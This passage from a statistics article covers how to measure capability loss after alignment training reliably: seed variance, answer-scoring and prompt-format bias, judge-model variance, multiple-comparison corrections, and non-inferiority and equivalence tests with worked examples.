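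*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary between repeated evaluations on small sets of mathematics problems. Nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters were each evaluated 20 times. Only the sampling seed changed, so the results don't measure variation between training runs. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the competition sets AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems). The 15-point figure may describe a range, because 30 independent answers can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points (own calculation). The largest standard deviation for AIME'24 in the paper's table of final results is 8.9 points.

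One model in that table, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs. Averaging the runs reduces the prediction noise to 1.5 points. But at this accuracy, a score based on one answer to each of 30 random questions has a total standard error of 8.3 points, and removing the single-run prediction noise leaves 6.7 points of data noise (own calculation: √(8.3² − 4.8²)). An interval based only on the ten runs would extend about 3.4 points on either side of the average, but the interval for a claim about competition mathematics in general should extend about 13.5. Part of the data noise cancels in a before-and-after comparison, but repeated runs can't be used to measure how much.

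Even these incomplete error bars were enough to overturn some published results. The reported gains for OpenRS, a set of models trained from this one by reinforcement learning, were 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. Over ten runs on AIME'24, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. A loss reported from a single run on such a test is equally suspect.

Some leaderboards still publish intervals based on repeated runs alone. Messing (2026) reanalysed one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks for AI agents, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals no longer separated any pair.

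Researchers can measure prediction noise more precisely from results on individual questions than from overall scores. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions with coin-toss answers. One method computed the variance of the five overall scores, and another computed the variance of the five answers to each question and then averaged it across questions. The first method's estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second's. The second method works because sampled answers to different questions are independent. It fails for noise from training seeds, because one training run can turn out worse on most questions at once.

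### How much do training runs differ?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares DPO with 19 of its variants. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method, on preferences between the model's own answers to mathematics problems, and tested the results on GSM8K. Ordinary DPO reached the 49.76% ± 2.27 quoted earlier. The published p-values fit only if ± means the standard deviation between runs, not the standard error of their average. The average of the five runs therefore has a standard error of 1.0 points. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs, the 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 and extends 2.8 points either side of the average (own calculation).

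The best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but the p-value of 0.013 missed the study's threshold of 0.0026, which is corrected for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. The paper recommends ordinary DPO and states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of one point. With a standard deviation of 2.27 points in both groups, the smallest difference that five seeds can detect with that power is about 4.6 points, even without the correction for multiple comparisons (own calculation). The experiment therefore can't rule out that some variants are two or three points better or worse than DPO.

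The figure of 2.27 is a doubtful measure of training randomness. The author later discovered that the software had never passed the seed to the component that orders the training data. In 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical for all five seeds, yet every method shows a spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points. The paper does not explain that spread or report whether ordinary DPO was one of the 12.

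After repairing the fault, the author trained DPO again with three seeds and got 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. The paper gives the standard deviation as 0.61 points, but the usual sample formula gives 0.75. The same formula gives 2.2 points for KTO, another preference method (own calculation). Before the repair, DPO had scored 51.18% with every seed tested in the main comparison. That score was higher than all three later scores, despite its apparent stability.

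The three DPO models could have been equally good and still produced the smaller spread. If each seed changed answers independently, two equally good models that disagreed on 10% of GSM8K's questions would vary by about this much. Independent changes could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, so a true standard deviation of 2.2 points would mean that some runs were better or worse on many questions together (own calculation).

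A standard deviation estimated from three runs is also imprecise. Its 95% interval extends from about half to six times the measured value, compared with 0.6 to 2.9 times for five runs. The estimates of 0.75 and 2.27 points are therefore compatible. The next table shows both applied to the invented GSM8K example, where accuracy fell by 1.97 points with a standard error of 1.00.

| Design | SE if training runs vary by 0.75 points | SE if they vary by 2.27 points |
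|---|---|---|
| One run, one answer per question | 1.25 | 2.48 |
| One run, eight answers per question | 1.06 | 2.39 |
| One run, ten times as many questions | 0.81 | 2.29 |
| Five runs, one answer per question | 1.05 | 1.42 |
| Five runs, eight answers per question | 0.82 | 1.26 |

(Own calculation, assuming that data noise and prediction noise contribute equally with one answer per question. The middle column is slightly too high, because some of the 0.75 points is question-level noise that the formula counts elsewhere.)

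With a single training run, the p-value for the drop rises from just under 0.05 to 0.12 or 0.43. If training runs vary by 2.27 points, even using ten times as many questions hardly helps.

In other studies, too, no single figure for seed variance fits all recipes. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model by reinforcement learning from two starting points. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of its overall accuracy was 0.19 points from one and 1.08 from the other, though even that nearly sixfold difference could be chance (two-sided p = 0.06, own calculation). In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI coding agents directed the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9 on code.

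How much scores vary between seeds also depends on the benchmark. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.3 points on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.26 points on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing (calculated here from the published variances). The paper suggests that larger datasets may explain the stable results.

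Training runs with the same overall score can still differ on some types of question. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports two seeds each of SimPO and KTO on Qwen3.5-9B. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on questions involving four events. The KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall and differed by 6.5 points on the four-event questions.

Seed variance may be smaller on benchmarks far from the training data, where researchers usually look for an alignment tax. The DPO study also tested models from six training methods on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and the best and worst methods were less than one point apart on each benchmark. If six different methods differ so little, different seeds of one method probably differ little too. But the training was light and covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for training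 on a large set of refusals.

The first few extra runs narrow the error bars most. If the standard deviation between runs is s, the 95% interval for the method's average is ±9.0s with two runs, ±2.5s with three, ±1.2s with five and ±0.7s with ten (own calculation). Extra runs cost little for small models. In the DPO study, one training run at 1.5 billion parameters took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so five runs would cost about $5 at the study's assumed price of $3 per hour. At 7 billion parameters, a run took about six hours, so five would cost about $90 (own calculation).

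### When the settings favour one checkpoint

Averaging more data reduces noise but not bias, an error that pushes every measurement in the same direction. If the prompt format makes a drop look one point larger than it is, and the standard error is 1.0 points, the 95% interval contains the true drop 83% of the time. With ten times as many questions, the interval narrows around the same wrong centre and contains the true drop only 11% of the time (own calculation).

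The DPO study scored Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K before and after further training, using both of the LM Evaluation Harness's methods for reading an answer. Strict matching accepts only a number that follows a particular marker, while flexible extraction takes a number from anywhere in the text, normally the last one.

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Strict matching | Change | Flexible extraction | Change |
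|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.69% | | 62.93% | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 18.04% | +7.35 | 44.28% | −18.65 |
| After DPO | 16.45% | +5.76 | 42.91% | −20.02 |
| After SimPO | 6.90% | −3.79 | 40.56% | −22.37 |

(Own calculation for the changes, in points.)

DPO raised accuracy by almost 6 points under strict matching but lowered it by 20 under flexible extraction. Both changes are highly significant even with the unpaired formula, with z-scores of 4.3 and 10.5 (own calculation). The paper reports a gain because its main comparison uses the strict scores. The flexible score is probably closer to the starting model's true ability, because strict matching rejected most of that model's correct answers. It is less certain that DPO really lowered accuracy by 20 points, since flexible extraction may misread the trained model's answers. Someone would have to read a sample of those answers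 to find out.

The choice between strict matching and flexible extraction also affects the study's headline finding that SimPO goes from worst at small scale to best at 7 billion parameters. At that size, SimPO ranked first of five methods with strict matching (85.82%) but fourth with flexible extraction (80.97%).

*vSkipper* (2026) shows how strict matching and flexible extraction can both fail in one comparison. It compared a model with a version modified to skip some layers (not alignment training) on the same 1,319 questions. Strict matching could not read 20.5% of the original model's answers but only 9.2% of the modified model's, and showed a gain of 5.31 points. Flexible extraction misread 38 answers, all from the modified model, and showed a loss of 5.53 points. If all 38 were correct, the true loss was about 2.7 points (own calculation). For both models, the team then used strict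 matching wherever it could read an answer and flexible extraction elsewhere.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this bias by comparing base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This training rewards correct solutions, mostly in mathematics, rather than preferred behaviour. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, one 7-billion-parameter model's measured gain was 30.6 points when the scoring program read only answers inside a box, a formatting command for final answers, and 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated in the text of the same outputs. The base model often wrote "The correct answer is B" without a box, while the trained model had learned to use one.

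Across four such pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from the answer format. When Lyu had other language models read a sample of the answers instead, the share was 77%. The share was almost zero for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, so there is no standard correction for published results. Alignment training that teaches a model to answer in conversational sentences could have the opposite effect, lowering its score without reducing its capability.

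Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect, because they show a base model what kind of answer to write. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the base version of Gemma-2-9B scored 50% on GSM8K without examples and 76% with three. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.5%, so tuning appears to add 36.5 points over the first base score but 10.5 over the second (own calculation). If tuning had damaged some of the model's ability, a comparison with the first score would have been much more likely to hide the damage.

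The effect of a chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message starts and ends, is harder to judge because its direction depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models scored about 60% higher on mathematics problems without a template. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models consistently did worse without one. But *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the template lowered accuracy for all six models tested on a sample of 200 problems. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect for their own pair.

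Using identical settings for both checkpoints does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Alignment Pretraining* evaluated every model with the temperature and worked examples that gave its models the best results as a group. That is a reasonable compromise, but those settings can still suit some models better than others. Using different settings for each model makes a drop harder to explain. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model that completed sentences scored 0.116 higher than its instruction-tuned version, which answered through a chat interface. Both the weights and the interface changed, so the comparison can't show which caused the loss.

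A lab can separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt format by testing the checkpoints from before and after alignment training in both formats. It can then choose the better format for each checkpoint using questions set aside for that purpose, and compare the checkpoints in those formats on the remaining questions. The difference in scores estimates the loss of ability. Comparing both checkpoints in the chat format alone instead estimates the change that users of that format would notice.

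Lyu's method tests the effect of the scoring program without generating new answers. Researchers save the outputs and score them again with a second program that applies the same rules to both models. An unreadable answer counts as wrong, since leaving it out could raise a model's score by removing hard questions. Researchers should also report the share of each model's answers that the program could read. In Lyu's main comparisons, that share was 87% before training and 88% after.

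The format of responses can also vary between training seeds, which makes formatting bias look like noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy differed by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any tested change in data or recipe. The share of responses missing the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across the same seeds, so the spread in accuracy depends partly on how the scoring program treats a missing line.

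The limit on answer length is also worth checking. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a low limit reduced scores, particularly on problems that need long solutions. If alignment training makes a model wordier, the limit will cut off more of its answers and create an apparent loss of capability.

The same team reports that a model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Sampling noise probably explains some of that, since it would typically produce a range of more than 4 points even with ten runs on each cluster (own calculation). Running both checkpoints on the same hardware and software removes most of this problem at no cost.

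### When another model scores the answers

Essays, summaries and other open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers often ask a language model to judge them. The usual standard error covers the choice of questions but not the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. Messing's total evaluation error adds these sources. In simplified form,

Var(score) = I/N + P/V + J/M + further terms for their interactions,

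where I, P and J are the variances due to test items, prompt wordings and judges, and N, V and M are the numbers of each. With one judge and one prompt, the second and third terms stay the same however many items the test has.

In tests of safety and political ideology, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, somewhat above the 40 to 60% quoted earlier. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error but require nine times as many evaluations.

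In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals became less reliable with more data. The simulations were based on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers, but used model judges instead of human voters. Intervals from one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

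On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for only 2.7%. The 2.7% excludes one prompt that did not ask for a letter answer and led to many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share to 70%.

The correction could be smaller for a drop than for a single score, because if the same judge marks both checkpoints, its general strictness cancels in the difference. It could also be larger, because a preference for one checkpoint's style remains in the difference, and alignment training often changes style, for example by making answers longer or more cautious. Messing's model does not include this interaction between the judge and the system under test.

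Researchers can check whether the drop depends on the judge by calculating it separately for each one. Suppose three judges give drops of 1, 2 and 6 points, for an average of 3.0 (invented numbers). If the judges are treated as a random sample of possible judges, the 95% interval runs from a gain of 3.6 points to a loss of 9.6 (own calculation). This interval doesn't include noise from the questions or the training run.

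## How should drops on several benchmarks be combined?

Papers on alignment training usually give a table of five to ten benchmarks, then single out the worst drop or report the average. The error bar of a single benchmark doesn't apply to either number. The worst drop looks bad partly because it was chosen for being the worst. If training changed nothing and each of eight drops had a standard error of 1 point, the largest would still average 1.4 points (own calculation).

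### False alarms in a table of eight

If no capability has changed, eight independent two-sided tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one false alarm. Some false alarms would be apparent gains, so the chance of at least one false loss is lower, at 18% (own calculation).

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With eight benchmarks, a drop counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The study of 19 DPO variants got its threshold of 0.0026 this way.

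Holm's procedure is less strict and gives the same protection. The researcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the researcher stops and treats that result and all later ones as non-significant. In this invented example, four of eight p-values are below 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant after correction? |
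|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | yes, with both |
| 0.0065 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | only with Holm |
| 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | no |
| 0.030 | 0.00625 | not reached | no |

In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) recommend Holm's procedure because it works however the benchmarks are related. They used it to compare two part-of-speech taggers across 23 languages. Eleven differences had p-values below 0.05, and six remained significant after the correction.

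The correction must cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. *evalci* illustrates this with the published MMLU scores of nine models. Ranking them involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking are not significant, although each would have been if tested alone, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03 (own calculation, unpaired formula).

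Protecting against false alarms reduces power. For eight benchmarks, a Bonferroni correction raises the factor in the formula for the minimum detectable effect from 2.80 to 3.58. On GSM8K with a flip rate of 10%, this raises the smallest detectable drop from 2.4 to 3.1 points (own calculation).

### The error bar of an average

A single test on the average avoids the correction, provided the researcher chose the average before seeing the results. If T benchmarks share no questions, the standard error of their unweighted average drop is

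SE (average) = (1/T) √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_T²).

The sum adds squared standard errors, so the smallest benchmark can account for most of it. The next table covers five benchmarks, with an assumed flip rate of 10% on each.

| Benchmark | Questions | SE of the drop | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.27 points | 1% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.32 points | 1% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.87 points | 10% |
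| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.92 points | 11% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.47 points | 77% |

(Own calculation: paired formula, independent questions.)

The average has a standard error of 0.56 points. HumanEval contributes only 0.6% of the questions but more than three quarters of the variance. A net loss of eight HumanEval problems, with no change elsewhere, lowers the average by 1.0 point (p = 0.08). Adding any number of MMLU questions would leave the standard error at 0.56. Sampling several answers to each HumanEval problem would reduce it much more and would take little compute.

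Adding a benchmark can make the average less precise. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) uses the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition as one of its benchmarks. Adding AIME to the table as a sixth benchmark, at the same flip rate, would raise the standard error of the average from 0.56 to 1.07 points (own calculation).

This error bar applies only to the average over these particular benchmarks. For a claim about capability in general, the benchmarks are a sample, so the error bar should also reflect how much the drops differ between them. With invented drops of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 3.0 points, the average drop is 1.0 points, and an interval based on the spread of the five drops extends from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 2.5 (own calculation).

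In an average, a gain on one benchmark can also offset a loss on another. Drug trials face the same problem when they combine several outcomes into one "composite endpoint". The US FDA notes that a single test on the composite needs no correction for multiple testing, but advises carefully examining the effect on each component.

### Three tests for paired results

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine benchmarks when the researcher knows how many answers changed on each. All three build on the one-sided McNemar's test and check whether the model got worse on at least one benchmark.

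The **pooled test** is a single McNemar test on the total losses (b) and total gains (c) across all benchmarks. Every question has equal weight, so large benchmarks dominate. Splitting a benchmark into subtasks does not change the result.

The **largest-drop test** computes McNemar's z-score, (b − c)/√(b + c), for each benchmark and keeps only the largest. To find out how large that value would be by chance, a computer runs many simulations, each of which decides the direction of every flip by a coin toss, recalculates all the z-scores and records the largest. The p-value is the share of simulations whose largest z-score is at least as high as the real one. Because every simulation also keeps only its largest z-score, the p-value accounts for having picked the worst benchmark.

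**Fisher's method** computes a one-sided p-value for each benchmark and combines them into

χ² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T).

If nothing changed, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. It grows when one p-value is tiny or when several are moderately small, so a model can fail the test without a significant loss on any single benchmark.

Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 benchmarks, each with 500 to 10,000 questions and a flip rate of 10%. With no true change, all three tests had false alarm rates at or below about 5%. The pooled test was the most powerful when every benchmark had the same small loss, and the largest-drop test was the most powerful when only one benchmark had a loss. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases. The next table gives the approximate power for eight benchmarks of 5,250 questions each, with true losses of the size they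 simulated.

| True loss | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points on all eight | 83% | 38% | 78% |
| 1.6 points on one, none on the others | 36% | 89% | 74% |

(Own calculation: normal approximation, one-sided 5% level.)

Fisher's method is reasonable when a researcher does not know whether alignment training does broad or narrow damage, but it requires independent benchmarks. In a simulation by Dror and colleagues with 100 tests, many of them correlated, and no true differences, Fisher's method produced a false alarm 23.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni. Benchmarks that share questions are not independent. If the claim is about the training method, drops from one training run are not independent either, because an unlucky seed can lower several scores together. For that claim, a researcher should combine the benchmarks within each run and then compare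 the runs.

Kübler and colleagues flag a model as worse if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. They acknowledge that this rule guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%, although the rate in their simulations was lower.

### A loss that two of three tests found

The three tests give different results for one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stores the model's weights in 8 bits and keeps the rest of the computation at 16 bits. Its pooled accuracy fell by 0.11 points, which is not significant (p = 0.21). But the largest-drop test gave p = 0.014 and Fisher's method gave p = 0.013, so the any-of-three rule flags it.

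| Benchmark | Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop (points) | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | −0.07 | 0.65 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | 1.09 | 0.004 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 30 | 26 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | −0.21 | 0.93 |
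| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 10 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

(Own calculation for the last two columns, from the published counts.)

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of weights. MMLU-Pro and BBH supply 70% of the questions, and the model improved slightly on both. The unweighted average of the six drops is 0.52 points, almost five times the pooled figure. Its standard error is 0.27 and its two-sided p-value is 0.05 (own calculations). A researcher who looked at all these results before choosing a method could report either a loss or no significant change.

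The evidence for a loss depends heavily on 21 flips on GPQA. Without that benchmark, Fisher's method gives p = 0.17 (own calculation). There may also be fewer than 21 independent flips. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as a set of 448 questions, 198 of which form GPQA Diamond. The LM Evaluation Harness runs both sets and an extended version, which accounts for the other 546 of the 1,192 questions. The extended version contains all 448 questions, so the harness probably runs some questions two or three times.

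If copies of a question always flipped together, the one-sided p-value for GPQA would rise from 0.004 to about 0.03. Fisher's method would then give about 0.05, and the largest-drop test well over 0.1 (own calculation, using the design effect). The true values probably lie between these and the published ones, because copies need not flip together.

Other versions of the model make a loss specific to GPQA less plausible. The 4-bit version is compressed much more heavily than the 8-bit version, yet its net loss on GPQA was only 7 answers, compared with 13. After Holm's correction across all 13 compressed versions, neither the largest-drop result nor the Fisher result for the 8-bit version is significant (own calculation).

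However, in a separate experiment, Kübler and colleagues tested a version labelled "w816", presumably the same one, on TruthfulQA, scoring answers by how much their wording overlapped with correct reference answers. The score fell from 59.22% to 58.21% (p = 0.0014). The 8-bit weights therefore plausibly did slight damage, but the claim that they harmed performance on graduate-level science in particular needs a new test on other questions.

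### When one skill is the hypothesis

Sometimes a loss on one skill is the main concern from the start. A company that builds a mathematics tutor cares more about GSM8K than about the average. A lab that trains a model to refuse dangerous chemistry requests has reason to expect a loss on ordinary chemistry questions, and a pooled test over 25,000 mostly unrelated questions could easily miss it.

If the researcher names one skill before seeing any results, they can test it at the full 5% significance level. On GSM8K with a flip rate of 10%, the test then has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 2.4 points. If the researcher instead tests eight benchmarks with a Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting the same loss drops to 53% (own calculation).

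Medical regulators require such choices in advance. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that false conclusions become more likely as researchers analyse more of a trial's outcomes without adjustment. Its earlier draft, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2017), divides outcomes into primary, secondary and exploratory ones, and says researchers should always decide in advance which is which. Researchers studying alignment training could name GSM8K as their primary benchmark, apply Holm's procedure to a short list of secondary benchmarks if GSM8K shows a significant loss, and label all other benchmarks exploratory.

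Whether a paper needs to correct for multiple tests depends on its claim. A paper that claims a loss on at least one of eight benchmarks has eight chances of a false positive and must correct for them. A paper that claims a loss on all eight needs a p-value below 0.05 on every one, but no correction, because a single non-significant result leaves the claim unsupported. This requirement makes false positives rare but causes many real losses to be missed.

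A surprising drop on a benchmark that nobody named in advance still deserves attention. According to the draft guidance, as quoted by the regulatory affairs organisation RAPS, analyses chosen after a trial has failed can suggest hypotheses but "do not yield definitive results". For an alignment study, the next step is to write new questions on the same skill, or find a second benchmark for it, and test the two checkpoints again. Because this new test has only one hypothesis, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

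## How can a study show that alignment training cost nothing?

A study can show that a capability loss is smaller than an amount chosen in advance, called the margin, but not that it is exactly zero, because every measured drop has an error bar. This requires a different kind of test, because an ordinary significance test measures evidence against the assumption that there is no loss.

Suppose accuracy on GSM8K falls by 1.0 point after alignment training, with a flip rate of 10%. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.7, but many papers would report that the model kept its ability because the p-value is 0.25. If the true loss were 1.5 points, about six in ten studies of this size would find no significant change (own calculation).

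In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of them concluded there was no effect from a non-significant result.

### Testing against a margin

In a **non-inferiority test**, the researcher assumes that the true loss is at least the margin m and looks for evidence against that assumption. They compute a 90% confidence interval for the loss, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured drop. If the upper end is below m, the model passes as non-inferior. A model that had really lost m points or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

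An **equivalence test** also checks that the model has not gained m points or more. The usual version, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), succeeds exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

A non-inferiority test is usually enough when studying the alignment tax, since few people would object to a gain in capability. An equivalence test is right for a claim that training left an ability unchanged.

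Lakens points out that a significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. The table shows one example of each, with a margin of 2 points and a flip rate of 10%.

| Benchmark | Drop | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | no | yes |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | yes | yes |
| GSM8K | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 | yes | no |
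| GSM8K | 1.0 | −0.4 to 2.4 | no | no |

(Own calculation with invented drops, in points. Negative values are gains.)

The last row is the example from above, and its result is inconclusive. The second row is consistent because a loss can be real and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports this outcome for four models. Their scores in the two languages differed significantly, by up to 4.8 points, but were equivalent within the benchmark's margin of 10.

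### How many questions does it take?

If there is no true loss, measured drops scatter around zero. For 80% of them to pass a non-inferiority test, the margin must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors. An equivalence test can fail in either direction, so each side may fail only 10% of the time. That raises 0.842 to 1.282 and the total to 2.93. Since the standard error is about √(f/n),

n ≈ 6.18 × f/m² for non-inferiority, and n ≈ 8.56 × f/m² for equivalence.

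| Margin | Questions for non-inferiority | Questions for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,200 | 8,600 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,140 |
| 3 points | 690 | 950 |
| 5 points | 250 | 340 |

(Own calculation: 10% flip rate, 80% power, no true difference, independent questions, rounded.)

Detecting a one-point loss under the same conditions takes 7,850 questions, which is between the two figures in the first row. At a flip rate of 10%, HellaSwag, MMLU-Pro and MMLU are large enough for either test with a one-point margin. At 20%, only MMLU is large enough for non-inferiority, and none is large enough for equivalence. Even at 10%, the smallest margin GSM8K can support is 2.2 points for non-inferiority and 2.5 for equivalence.

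A small true loss makes it much harder to show that the loss is below a given limit. If training really lowers the score by half a point, showing that the loss is less than one point takes about 24,700 questions, because the test has to distinguish a loss of 0.5 points from a loss of 1.0 (own calculation).

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives the number of questions needed for a two-point margin on eleven benchmarks, based on flip rates measured in compressed models. The figures include 2,164 questions for MMLU and 1,184 for GSM8K. Singh describes these as sample sizes for TOST with 80% power, but the formula uses a z-value of 0.842 for power, which is correct only for non-inferiority. With that many questions, an equivalence test would pass only 60% of the time when there is no true difference. The correct figures are about 3,000 for MMLU and 1,640 for GSM8K (own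 calculation). GSM8K has 1,319 questions, which is enough to meet Singh's figure but not the corrected one.

More test questions don't help if the uncertainty comes from the training runs. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a model, with eight seeds each. On GSM8K, the averages differed by 0.08 points and were equivalent within one point. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, the averages differed by 0.30 points, but scores varied so much between seeds that the 90% interval ran from −1.6 to 2.2 (own calculation from the published 95% interval), which was too wide to establish equivalence within two points.

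### An equivalence test of DPO on Qwen3.5-4B

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, planned an equivalence test before the main experiment and used it to measure the capability loss from DPO. The baseline was a Qwen3.5-4B checkpoint that Yuan had already fine-tuned on 862 examples of work with company filings, so the results show only the loss from the DPO that followed.

DPO used 549 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In 378 of them, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. The other 171 trained the model to prefer the right software tool to a wrong one. Yuan used length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens so that the model can't succeed on length alone. An extra term in the training objective rewarded the model for reproducing the preferred answers.

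Yuan repeated this training with eight seeds and tested every model on three tasks of 160 items each:

- **Extraction:** read a passage from a filing and return the company's stock ticker, the section and the date.
- **JSON calls:** write a command in JSON, a structured text format, that names a tool and its inputs.
- **Routing:** sort a request into one of five categories by replying with its label.

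The margin was 5 points in either direction. To pass, a task needed two 90% intervals inside the margin, one across seeds and one across items. The change also had to be no more than 5 points in at least seven of the eight seeds.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across items | Seeds within 5 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 | 8 of 8 | equivalent |
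| JSON calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | not equivalent |

(Changes and intervals in points. Here negative values are losses.)

For JSON calls, both intervals exclude zero, which is good evidence of a real loss. The test failed because the interval across items includes losses of up to 5.31 points, just outside the 5-point margin. This does not show that the loss is larger than 5 points, and the data show a loss above 5 points only for routing.

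Routing also varied widely between seeds, with losses from 16.9 to 45.0 points. Halfway through training, almost 20% of the routing answers were labels the model had invented, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. That share later fell to about 11%, but the model chose wrong categories more and more often. Yuan suggests that training towards long answers did most damage to the task with the shortest answers, but doesn't claim that three tasks are enough to show this.

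### Why 45 losses gave such a wide interval

Across the eight JSON models, 45 answers changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The baseline had missed only two items, so few answers could improve. The losses fell on only 17 of the 160 items, and five items accounted for 28 of them. One item changed from right to wrong in seven of the eight models.

The interval across items comes from a bootstrap over the items, with each item's result averaged over the eight models. A resample that includes the five fragile items twice shows a much larger loss than one that misses them. If the 45 losses had fallen on 45 different items, the average loss would have been the same, but the interval would have run from about −4.2 to −2.8 and the task would have passed (own calculation).

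The loss is hard to generalise. In 35 of the 45 cases, the model named the right tool but gave the wrong stock ticker, so the loss on a new set of JSON tasks would depend largely on how many contain a ticker that the model confuses.

### A collapse that never happened

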